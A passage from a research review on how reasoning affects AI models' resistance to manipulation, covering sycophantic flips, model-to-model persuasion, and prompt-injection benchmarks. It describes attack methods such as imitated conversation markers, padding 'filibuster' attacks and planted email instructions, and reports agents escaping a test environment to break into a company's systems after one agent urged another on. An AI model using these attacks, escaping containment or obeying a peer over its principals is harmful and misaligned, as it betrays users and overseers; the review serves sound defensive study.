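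Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the chain of thought and the answer. The breakdown of flips supports a more favourable reading, in which thinking prevents most flips caused by bad arguments but leaves a small number where the argument is good and the answer doesn't follow it. Those cases rose from 13% to 51% of flips with thinking on, mainly because the other flips became much rarer. The figures for thinking off are also hard to interpret, because without a separate chain of thought, the only reasoning to grade is what the model writes alongside its answer, which leaves less room for the two to differ.

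### Correct chains followed by wrong answers

In one published example, Qwen3-32B was asked a question about where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found, and it correctly chose option C. After a single "Are you sure?", it worked through the options again in its chain of thought and decided that C was right, but then told the user the answer was D.

Qwen3-32B was judging its own chains, so it may have reported a clear conclusion where there was none. To check this, Li and colleagues gave 100 chains from such mismatches to GPT-4o as a second judge. It chose the same option as Qwen3-32B for 86 chains and a different one for 1, and found no clear conclusion in the other 13. It found a clear conclusion in all 100 chains from a comparison group where both chain and answer were right. Some of the mismatched chains were therefore less decisive than Qwen3-32B's labels suggest. Without the disputed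 cases, the share of flips with a correct chain would be closer to 44% than 51%.

Both judges read at most 6,000 characters of each chain, roughly a thousand words, so they could have missed a change of conclusion near the end of a longer chain. This is a realistic concern because Feng and colleagues found that when models gave way on factual questions, the most common pattern was for the chain to support one answer, or none, and then abruptly switch to the user's option in its conclusion.

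A second check, which does not depend on a judge, uses the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token before it writes each one. Li and colleagues looked at these probabilities right after the chain of thought, where the answer letter would come. In 80 mismatched cases, the correct letter had an average probability of 82% and was the most likely letter 84% of the time. The chain of thought had apparently led the model to the correct letter, but its reply contained a different one.

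They suggest that the option letter the user gave draws the model's attention as it writes the reply, since the damage was concentrated in rounds where the user had named a wrong option. This can't explain every case, because in the tonsil example the user had not mentioned any option.

Chance may also contribute. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so an answer with an 82% probability of being right will sometimes come out wrong, and eight rounds give eight opportunities for this. Generating many replies from the same chain would show how often it happens. A control in which the user repeats the question eight times without pushback would also help, but neither study reports one.

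Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning and stated answer can mismatch without pressure from a user. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* tested models on logic problems in which familiar operations had unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on problems seven steps deep. In all 31, its reasoning was correct but its stated answer was wrong, even though no user had disagreed with it. Some of the mismatches in Qwen3-32B may likewise be ordinary slips rather than concessions to the user.

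### Mathematics and other models

On 700 grade-school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-32B with thinking on gave up a correct answer only 4.3% of the time, and its chain of thought was still right in 32% of those flips (8 of 25). Li and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the chain and the final answer is less likely here because the answer is the last number in the calculation. The explanation is sensible, but with only 25 flips, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 52%.

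Multiple-choice letters do not seem to be the cause. When the researchers removed the options from the general-knowledge questions and asked for short written answers, the chain of thought was still right in 55.1% of first flips.

The size of the effect varies with the set-up. In a separate experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, the researchers kept the messages in a fixed order and used a different judge. With thinking on, the chain was right in 69% of Qwen3-32B's first flips, compared with 51% in the main experiment. With thinking off, the figure was 36% to 40% for the three smallest models, far above the 13% to 15% in the main experiment. Thinking still raised the share at every model size.

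Evidence from other developers' models is limited because they seldom flipped. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes its reasoning in a separate channel, still reasoned correctly in 9 of 17 flips on MMLU-Pro. Gemma-4-31B did so in only 2 of 9. The researchers had turned off Gemma's thinking mode and asked it to write its steps in the reply, and they conclude that mismatches between reasoning and answer depend on having a separate reasoning channel. But Gemma might differ for some other reason. Testing it with thinking mode on would distinguish between the two explanations.

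### When the chain gives way too

A larger comparison of commercial models found almost no mismatches. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) showed five reasoning models pictures of clocks, diseased tissue, mathematical figures and people, and asked a question about each. When a model answered correctly, a user asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways. After a single message, Gemini 3 Flash gave up the fewest correct answers for the user's answer, an average of 17%, and Mistral Small 4 gave up the most, at 60%. Plainly stating the wrong answer was the most effective approach overall, ahead of claiming authority or consensus. The length of a model's chain of thought was not consistently related to how often it gave way.

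When these models gave up a correct answer under pressure, they nearly always did so in both the reasoning chain and the final answer. The rates for the two differed by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and by 0.8 points when the pressure came in a second message after the model's first answer.

Differences in grading may explain some of the disagreement with the May study. Islam and colleagues' judges saw the chain and the final answer together and looked for any sign that the reasoning had yielded to the user. Seeing that the answer changed may make a judge more likely to find such signs in the chain. The judge in the May study saw only the chain and had to name the option it supported, so a chain that wavered and then recovered would count as correct.

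A further experiment by Islam and colleagues partly reconciles the two sets of results. In cases where a model had given way under all five kinds of pressure, they replaced its reasoning chain with the correct one it had written without pressure. The user's wrong claim stayed in the conversation, and the model had to write only the final answer. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of cases with mathematical figures, but only 31.4% of those with tissue images.

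So on most of the tissue questions, models under pressure gave a wrong answer straight after a correct chain, the same mismatch seen in Qwen3-32B. The contrast with mathematics also fits the explanation for the arithmetic problems, that an answer follows the chain more reliably when the model has to calculate it. The tissue questions all require a yes or no, so a model that guesses will be right half the time. Some of the "correct" chains may therefore have defended a guess, and a guess gives a model little basis for keeping its answer when someone contradicts it.

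### Making the answer match the chain

Li and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer again in line with its chain of thought whenever the judge found that the chain and the answer disagreed. This was meant to fix wrong answers that followed correct chains, but it made the model worse.

| Questions | Interventions that corrected an answer | Interventions that spoiled one | Change in final accuracy | Change in flip rate |
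|--|--|--|--|--|
| General knowledge | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points | +11.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points | +9.3 points |

On the arithmetic problems, it changed accuracy by just 0.1 points, since there were few disagreements to repair.

The researchers propose that a reasoning chain written under pressure discusses both the correct option and the one the user is pushing, so a model that rewrites its answer to match the chain may pick up either. They recommend influencing the model's choice of words as it writes its answer, but did not build a defence that does this.

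Another likely reason is that a disagreement between the answer and the chain does not show which is wrong. An intervention can only lower accuracy by changing a correct answer, so many of these disagreements probably involved a correct answer and a mistaken chain. The probability check included 197 cases of this kind and 80 in which the chain was right and the answer was wrong. In the 197 cases, the model gave the correct letter even though that letter's probability at the end of the chain averaged 5%. If these counts reflect how often each kind occurs, Qwen3-32B's answer was right more often than its chain when the two disagreed, and forcing the answer to match the chain would spoil more answers than it fixed, even if the model followed its chain perfectly.

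## Models persuading models, and telling good advice from bad

The messages that made Qwen3-32B give up correct answers were scripted and contained no arguments. Another model can write a new argument for every question, and this is increasingly common because developers build systems in which several AI agents share a task and read each other's messages. Thinking gives a model some protection against being talked out of a correct answer. But the other model may be right, so the model receiving the advice also has to tell good advice from bad.

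### Talking each other out of correct answers

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested seven models in pairs, with one as persuader and the other as listener. (This is a different group from the one that devised the hijacking attack.) Three of the models could run with thinking on or off. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and each listener faced only questions it had first answered correctly. The researchers told the persuader to assume a particular wrong answer was correct and explain why it made sense. The listener then saw the question again with this argument and replied with a letter. The persuasion rate is the share of questions on which the listener switched to the persuader's answer.

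Models that ranked lower on a mathematics test were easier to persuade, while the persuader's rank mattered much less. Turning on thinking in the listener lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the listener saw only the persuader's finished argument, and by 10.4 points when it also saw the persuader's chain of thought.

These figures may understate the benefit of thinking. A model usually answers more questions correctly with thinking on, so the thinking listeners probably had to defend their answers to some harder questions. The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern across models, because the correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always D. When the researchers swapped the letters, the rates changed but the pattern stayed the same.

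The evidence is weaker for matters of opinion, on which the models were easier to persuade overall. In one test, a score of 1 meant that the listener had moved all the way to the persuader's position. With Qwen2.5-7B as the persuader, Hunyuan-7B scored 0.87 without thinking and 0.53 with it. Zhao and colleagues use this pair as their example of how thinking helps, but with the other three persuaders, Hunyuan-7B's scores with and without thinking differed by 0.04 or less.

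### Padding works almost as well as reasoning

Showing the listener the persuader's chain of thought raised the persuasion rate on factual questions by 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the chain with other text. They ran this test on only one pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B persuading Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that does not reason before answering.

| Text added to the argument | Persuasion rate |
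|--|--|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

The real chain added 19.5 points and the padding added 16.0, so about four-fifths of the effect needed no reasoning. Lengthening the padding from 20 tokens to 1,000 raised the rate from 47.0% to 67.8%.

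Repetition mattered less than it appears to in the table. In another test, the researchers kept the added text at 362 tokens, the average length of a real chain, and varied how often it stated the conclusion. Stating it once and filling the rest with padding persuaded the listener about 73% of the time, and stating it ten times did no better.

The listener's response also depended on the chain's content. Gemini's chain made the argument less persuasive than no chain. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to poor or conflicting reasoning. Another possible explanation is that Gemini, a much stronger model that could identify the right answer, mentioned it in the chain while defending the wrong one. If the listener had responded only to length, Gemini's chain would have persuaded it too. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have accepted conclusions without supporting reasons, but to have been less persuaded when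 the chain contained reasons against them.

Padding might also work by distracting the listener. It came between the question and the reply, so it may have weakened the listener's attention to the question instead of making the argument more convincing, much as long puzzles seem to weaken refusals. Putting the same padding before the question would help separate these explanations. Repeating the test on a reasoning model would also be useful, since the result so far comes from one weak listener.

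If stronger models share this weakness, an agent could sway a group decision just by writing more than the others, which Zhao and colleagues call a filibuster attack. They also found that Llama-3-8B changed DeepSeek-R1's opinions in 10.9% of attempts when it argued directly, but in 31.7% when two other models relayed the argument in their own words. Adding a third intermediary reduced the rate to 21.2%. On factual questions, relaying made little difference.

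### Strong persuaders and strong targets

Other studies also find that a model's general ability poorly predicts how well it persuades. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) had models try to convince one another of false statements. The best persuader was Falcon-3-7B, a small open-weight model, although it succeeded less than half the time. GPT-4o was the hardest to persuade.

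Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested how well ten newer models could manipulate another model's vote. Success rates ranged from 65.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. The four models the paper lists as reasoning models averaged 81.2%, and the six it lists as standard models averaged 81.1%.

The labels are doubtful because Gemini 3 Pro is listed as a standard model but discussed as a reasoning model. Moving it to the reasoning group makes the averages 83.5% and 78.8%, still a small difference compared with the spread among individual models. The ranking also depended on the task. Doubao was the best at manipulating votes but had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes, at 82.2%. A model may also score low because it is reluctant to manipulate, not because it is bad at it.

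Persuading and resisting are also largely separate skills. In *AREG*, Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim had leading models negotiate over money, with one trying to extract it and the other trying to keep it. The correlation between success in the two roles was only 0.33. Defenders generally had the advantage, and asking for verification worked better for them than simply refusing.

So the target's ability seems to matter more than the persuader's, at least when the persuader only has to write a plausible argument. Reasoning may help an attacker more when the attack takes planning, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 was better than DeepSeek-V3 at tricking Zhou and colleagues' simulated victim.

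### Why resistance is only half the skill

Developers can train a model to resist persuasion. Liu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 models for keeping their positions while another model argued with them. This cut the average change in the 7-billion-parameter model's opinions by about 60%, without lowering its scores on programming and science tests. But those tests don't measure whether the model would still change its position when it should.

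A model that never changed its mind in response to an argument would keep every mistake, however clearly someone explained the error. The ability to resist bad arguments while accepting good ones is called epistemic vigilance. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and others introduced the term to describe how people judge whether a speaker is reliable and makes sense.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested how well seven models tell good advice from bad. They first asked each model every question four times and kept the questions on which it gave the same answer each time. A scripted user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user disagreed without giving a reason, claimed expertise, repeated the demand, or cited a textbook, which was real if the user was right and invented otherwise.

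This gives two rates. H is how often the model accepts a valid correction, and F is how often it accepts a false one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made under uncertainty, combines them into two other measures:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity measures how much more readily a model accepts valid corrections than false ones, and is zero if it accepts both equally often. Bias measures the model's general reluctance to accept corrections, valid or false, and is negative if it accepts them easily.

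For example, when the user kept repeating the demand, Ministral 3 14B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, accepted 91.7% of valid corrections and 69.3% of false ones. Since z(0.917) is about 1.39 and z(0.693) about 0.50, d′ is about 0.9 and c is about −0.9. Because the model also accepted most false corrections, the first rate alone would overstate how well it learns from its mistakes.

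| Model and type of pressure | Accepted false corrections | Accepted valid corrections | d′ | c |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, claimed expertise | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro, repetition | 21.3% | 82.8% | 1.72 | −0.07 |
| Ministral 3 14B, repetition | 69.3% | 91.7% | 0.87 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, cited textbook | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

GPT-6 Luna Pro was more willing to accept corrections under repetition than under claimed expertise. It accepted four times as many false corrections and many more valid ones. Its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell valid corrections from false ones, was the same in both conditions.

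The best level of reluctance depends on how often users are right. If half of all challenges were valid, and we ignore switches to a third answer, GPT-6 Luna Pro would end up with the right answer about 75% of the time under claimed expertise and 81% under repetition. If only one in ten were valid, the figures would be 91% and 79%. The model is more reluctant under claimed expertise, which makes it less accurate than under repetition in the first case and more accurate in the second. A more reluctant model always does better on flip rates, because they count only false challenges.

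### Which models could tell the difference

Only the two GPT-6 models distinguished valid corrections from false ones well, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9 under every kind of pressure. Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted at least 96% of all corrections, valid or false, and d′ means little when a model accepts nearly everything.

Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to accept a correction, and four of them worse at telling good corrections from bad. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted slightly more corrections backed by invented books than by real ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Stronger wording had little additional effect.

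A model can show sensitivity without judging the user's correction, because the questions it got right and wrong were different questions, and it may notice its own mistakes when it looks again. Basta and colleagues included a condition in which the user only asked the model to double-check. Ministral 3 14B then changed 38.8% of its wrong answers and 11.3% of its right ones, for a d′ of 0.91, about the same as under repeated pressure. GPT-6 Luna Pro had a d′ of 0.69 when asked to double-check and 1.72 under repeated pressure, so seeing the proposed answer seems to have helped it judge who was right.

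The study provides less evidence about whether reasoning helps models tell good advice from bad. It included GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro as lower- and higher-reasoning versions of one model, and the two had nearly the same sensitivity. But OpenAI adds roughly 1,400 tokens of hidden instructions to the Pro version, so reasoning is not the only difference. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran with reasoning off, but it is also an older model from another company. Testing it with reasoning on as well would be more informative.

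In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents. A written policy allowed them to change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. Five models never broke this rule, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which had given up between 55% and 97% of its correct answers under pressure. A model that is easily talked out of a correct answer may still follow a clear rule, at least when it can reliably check whether the rule applies. The main exception was Ministral 3 3B, for which the researchers counted 58 unauthorised changes, 45 of them after a claim of authority.

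### When a defence only adds stubbornness

Sensitivity and bias also show whether a defence helps a model tell valid corrections from false ones or just makes it accept fewer of both. Basta and colleagues told three models to treat insistence and claimed expertise as reasons to recheck an answer, but to change it only if the recheck or a sound argument supported the change. Under claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna's acceptance of false corrections fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but its acceptance of valid ones also fell, from 60.8% to 31.9%. Its sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, from 1.75 to 1.86, which was well within the margin of error.

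The instruction improved discrimination reliably only for Llama 3.3, which had been deferring to almost everyone. When a correction came with a claim of expertise, the model's acceptance rate fell from 97% to 11% for false corrections, but also from 99% to 38% for valid ones.

The same question applies to a defence that Zhao and colleagues tested. They told listeners to look for misleading statements in the other model's argument before answering, which reduced persuasion in several models. But the persuader in that test was always wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that the instruction can also keep a model from updating when it should.

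### Advisers that help and advisers that mislead

Agents can influence one another outside experiments too. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. Its recorded reasoning changed after the message, though a single case can't show that it would otherwise have held back.

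To study such influence, the researchers gave six models three kinds of task. The models had to find a safe download among websites containing viruses, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser. It knew the right choice and, depending on its instructions, either recommended it or steered the model away from it.

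With no adviser, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time on average. Good advice raised this to 91.1%, and bad advice lowered it to 30.6%. Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at a task is largely separate from vigilance, because success without advice correlated at only 0.28 with success under bad advice.

This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The correlation is based on only 18 combinations of model and task, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The models' average scores without advice also ranged only from 67% to 74%, which leaves little difference in skill to compare. The experiment does show that being able to do a task is not enough to protect a model from bad advice about it.

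The agents failed even though they could recognise bad recommendations. When the researchers asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 (harmful to the goal) to 1 (ideal), bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54. The agents did not act on this judgement, just as Yong and Bach's models complied with requests they recognised as harmful.

Robinson and colleagues therefore built a "vigilance harness", a program that makes the agent use its own ratings. It asks the model to choose an action without seeing the advice, and separately to rate the action the adviser recommended. If the two actions differ, the harness follows whichever has the greater weight. The agent's own choice has a weight equal to its usual success rate at the task. The adviser's weight starts at ½ and changes with each rating v. With the researchers' settings, the weight after a first positive rating is

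adviser's weight = ½ + ¼v²

In the shopping task, good advice had an average rating of 0.645, which gives the adviser a weight of about 0.60. The agents' own success rate was higher, at 0.68, so the harness would usually ignore even good advice. In the coding task, good advice had an average rating of 0.917, which gives the adviser a weight of 0.71. That is above the agents' success rate of 0.67, so the harness would follow good advice more often. Consistent with this calculation, agents with the harness and good advice succeeded 71.7% of the time at shopping, barely above the rate without advice, and 83.3% of the time at coding.

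The researchers also tried a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. The table shows average success over all three tasks.

| Protection | Bad advice | Good advice | Average of the two |
|--|--|--|--|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |

The harness limited the damage from bad advice much better than the warning did, but it also removed most of the benefit of good advice. If good and bad advice were equally common, agents using the harness would succeed 70.4% of the time, slightly below their 71.2% success rate with no adviser.

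## Instructions planted in what an AI agent reads

AI agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, who may plant instructions in them (prompt injection). Thinking made one Qwen model much more likely to carry out planted instructions, but it has mostly made Anthropic's models less likely to do so.

### Whose instruction counts

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request, calls a tool such as a search engine or an email program, reads the result, and decides what to do next. The model receives all of this as one long text, with markers showing which parts came from the user and which from a tool. This arrangement doesn't force the model to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions.

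*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is harmless when the user asks for it, so the model has to work out who gave the instruction and can't protect itself just by refusing harmful requests, as it can with most jailbreaks.

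The attack also fails if the model accepts the planted task but can't complete it:

attack success rate = chance of accepting the task × chance of completing it once accepted

Suppose a weak model accepts 60% of planted tasks and completes 40% of those, while a strong model accepts 40% and completes 90%. Attacks succeed 24% of the time against the weak model and 36% against the strong one, even though the strong one is harder to fool.

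### Qwen-Flash with thinking on and off

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks on Qwen-Flash, a commercial model from Alibaba, with thinking on and off. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does office work, books travel, handles Slack messages and manages a bank account. The simplest attack was a message in ordinary language, written as if it came from the user. The other three imitated the markers that separate the parts of a conversation, so that the planted text looked like a new request. The table shows attack success rates in percent, first with thinking off and then with it on.

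| Attack | Office work | Travel | Slack | Banking |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Plain message | 11.7 → 15.6 | 27.1 → 44.3 | 46.7 → 71.4 | 33.3 → 66.0 |
| Imitated markers, standard version | 39.6 → 53.2 | 77.1 → 86.4 | 90.5 → 84.8 | 57.6 → 79.9 |
| Imitated markers, earlier published method | 27.9 → 33.1 | 29.3 → 68.6 | 23.8 → 81.9 | 42.4 → 80.6 |
| Imitated markers, found by automated search | 55.8 → 67.5 | 87.1 → 98.6 | 100 → 96.2 | 75.7 → 91.7 |

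Thinking raised the success rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Slack, where the percentages imply 105 cases, so the rate fell by only six cases in one and four in the other. Those falls could be chance, as could the small rise for the plain message in office work, but the rises in banking and Slack are too large for that.

Deng and colleagues conclude that thinking makes the model better at carrying out planted tasks but not at detecting them. Their figures suggest that thinking also makes the model more likely to accept those tasks. With thinking off, the attack found by automated search succeeded in every Slack case, so Qwen-Flash could already complete all of those tasks. The plain message succeeded in only 46.7% of them, which suggests that the model didn't accept the task in the other cases. With thinking on, the plain message's success rate rose to 71.4%, which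 suggests that the model accepted more of the tasks.

This inference assumes that the planted tasks were equally hard to complete under both attacks. They may not have been, because the imitated markers made the user's original request look finished, while the plain message left the model with two tasks. Recording how often the model started a planted task, as well as how often it finished one, would separate acceptance from completion.

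### Recognising an attack without having to resist it

Another way to isolate recognition is to use a model only as a detector that labels each input as an attack or not. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) did this for the Singapore government's public chatbots. Their test set had 159 attacks and 770 harmless inputs, some of which looked like attacks.

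They scored each detector by combining its precision (the share of its alarms that were real attacks) with its recall (the share of attacks it caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With thinking off, GPT-5.1 caught 125 of the 159 attacks and raised 3 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.87. Gemini 3 Flash caught 146 but raised 37 false alarms, and scored 0.85. Turning thinking on lowered the score of every model tested.

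This evidence against thinking is limited in two ways. First, even with thinking off, the detectors had to classify the request, assess its harm and criticise their own first verdict before giving a final one, so turning thinking on only added to reasoning they already wrote out. The addition was small, with thinking capped at 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models and set to low for OpenAI's. Second, the attacks were messages to chatbots, including many jailbreaks, so the experiment did not test whether a model can spot an instruction hidden in a web page.

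Forged reasoning worked on GPT-5.1, but its success varies by model. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) found that it succeeded in up to 50% of runs against MiniMax-M2.5 but no more than 16% against GLM-5.2.

### Anthropic's models in both modes

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on prompt injection with thinking on and off, but some of those in its July 2026 system card were wrong. Gray Swan, which supplied the automated attacker, later found that the coding and computer-use runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had also used thinking. The error explains why thinking had seemed to make almost no difference to Claude Opus 5 in coding. Anthropic published corrected figures in September.

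The table combines these with the July figures for Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the error did not affect. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, and the models ran without the separate programs that Anthropic uses to detect injections.

| Test | Model | Success per attempt, thinking on | Success per attempt, thinking off | Scenarios with a success, on / off |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 23 / 38 of 40 |
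| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% | 27 / 29 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% | 7 / 4 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% | 40 / 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% | 36 / 40 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 7 / 9 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% | 1 / 4 of 14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% | 4 / 7 of 14 |

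Thinking lowered the attack success rate in five of the eight comparisons, by more than half in four of those. The three increases were smaller. For Sonnet 5 under the older attacker, successes rose from about 12 to 24 in 8,000 attempts. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, attacks succeeded slightly more often with thinking but in fewer scenarios.

The Opus 5 coding figures are hard to interpret because they partly reflect another model's answers. When a screening program flags a cybersecurity request as possibly dangerous, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. With the older attacker, this happened to 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. This fallback probably explains why the rate with thinking rose from 0.56% in July, when the test didn't include it, to 2.68% in September. No Sonnet 5 requests were passed on in that test, so the Sonnet 5 results show the effect of thinking more clearly.

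Halving the success rate per attempt did little to stop a persistent attacker. With thinking on, the stronger attacker still found at least one successful attack on Sonnet 5 in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios, though Gray Swan had trained this attacker on the same scenarios.

The July browser results, in which thinking seemed to make Opus 4.8 much easier to attack, are less certain. The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product where thinking cannot be turned off, according to the September card. Anthropic has not explained what the July figures without thinking measured, so they are poor evidence that thinking makes a browsing agent easier to manipulate.

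An agent's setting can matter more than whether thinking is on. According to VentureBeat, 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen with thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

### What a zero means

OpenAI and Google publish less about how thinking affects a model's vulnerability to prompt injection. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, for known attacks in connected apps, and that Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since reported attack success rates over repeated attempts for GPT-6 Astra, but it compared the model with an earlier one rather than with the same model in another mode.

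Even the best published results need to be read carefully. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. The model was tested with two safeguards, one that checks what tools return and another that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic found that 3.70% of attempts succeeded with thinking on but without these safeguards.

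Many failed attacks do not prove that an agent is safe. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, made this point about a public challenge in which some 6,000 injection attempts had failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that many failures would mean the chance was probably no higher than 0.05%. But a more sophisticated attacker may have a much better chance than the participants, and Willison still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage.

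### What public competitions found

Public competitions bring in attackers with many different ideas. Dziemian and colleagues describe one, hosted by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

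The correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack was weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. The competition's results can't show whether thinking made it more vulnerable, because the organisers turned thinking off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to be fair to models that can't think.

Two opposing effects of capability could explain the weak correlation. A more capable model may be better at spotting a planted instruction, but it is also better at following one while writing a reply that looks normal. The competition counted only attacks that succeeded from start to finish, so its results can't be used to separate these effects.

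The exact rates also depend on how people took part. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and the success rate counts every try. About 13% of the roughly 68,000 submitted attacks succeeded, compared with 3% of all attempts. Participants also chose which scenarios to attack, so the models did not all face the same mix. Many of the attacks were not specific to one model, however, and some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers.

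Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that tests every model against the same attacks. Anthropic reports September 2026 results from this benchmark, with thinking on for all models. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 (since replaced by Fable 5.2) and 4.8% against Opus 5. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

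Within a model family, more capable models sometimes resist injections better. In the July version of the benchmark, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, 30.4% against Terra, and 43.9% against Luna, the least capable. But Sol did hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%), and Meta's Muse Spark did better than either (16.5%). The differences between companies are larger than those within most families, which suggests that training against injections matters more than general ability. Willison also credits such training with making the attacks much harder.

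### Why thinking helped in earlier tests

The Qwen-Flash results seem to conflict with OpenAI's web page test and Wu and colleagues' planted questions, where longer thinking helped. The attacks in those studies were simpler, requiring a single word or an answer to an unrelated question, whereas an AgentDojo attack can require several correct actions. Wu and colleagues also told the model in their prompts to ignore any instructions in the text, as OpenAI did in its arithmetic tasks.

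The simplicity of an attack affects how often it works. Deng and colleagues compared five kinds of planted message on eight models, mostly with thinking off. Four simple kinds, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, succeeded between 4% and 7% of the time on average. The fifth kind, presented as coming from the user, succeeded 40% of the time.

But the simplicity of the attacks doesn't explain why thinking helps in one test and hurts in another. With Sonnet 5, thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate and made no clear difference against the older attacker. If thinking worked only against simple attacks, it should have helped least against the stronger attacker.

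The data better fit the other explanation, that thinking helps when a model has a clear rule about whose instructions to follow. Wu and colleagues' prompts supplied such a rule, and Anthropic's models have probably learned one in training. The plain message in AgentDojo exploits this rule's main weakness by claiming to be from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. A model that accepts this claim can reason carefully and still conclude that it should comply. This also agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' view that thinking helps a model apply its rules but doesn't necessarily help it tell instructions from data.

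The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the studies also differed in their models and in how they varied thinking. Wu and colleagues compared short chains of thought with long ones, while Deng and colleagues compared no thinking with some. If attack success rises and then falls as thinking gets longer, as it did for some of the harder attacks on o1, both results could hold for the same model. Researchers could test the rule by repeating the Qwen-Flash experiment with one added sentence telling the model that nothing in a tool's output comes from the user. If thinking then lowered the attack success rate instead of raising it, the missing rule would explain most of the conflict.

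## Whether being easy to manipulate shows that a model does not really reason

Being easy to manipulate doesn't show that a language model can't really reason, because the ability to reason and a weakness for manipulation often occur together, in people as well as in models. Some critics argue that people can manipulate models because models only imitate reasoning. They base this on mistakes that most people would avoid, such as an agent obeying a message from a stranger posing as the user.

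### The imitation argument

The argument has four steps:

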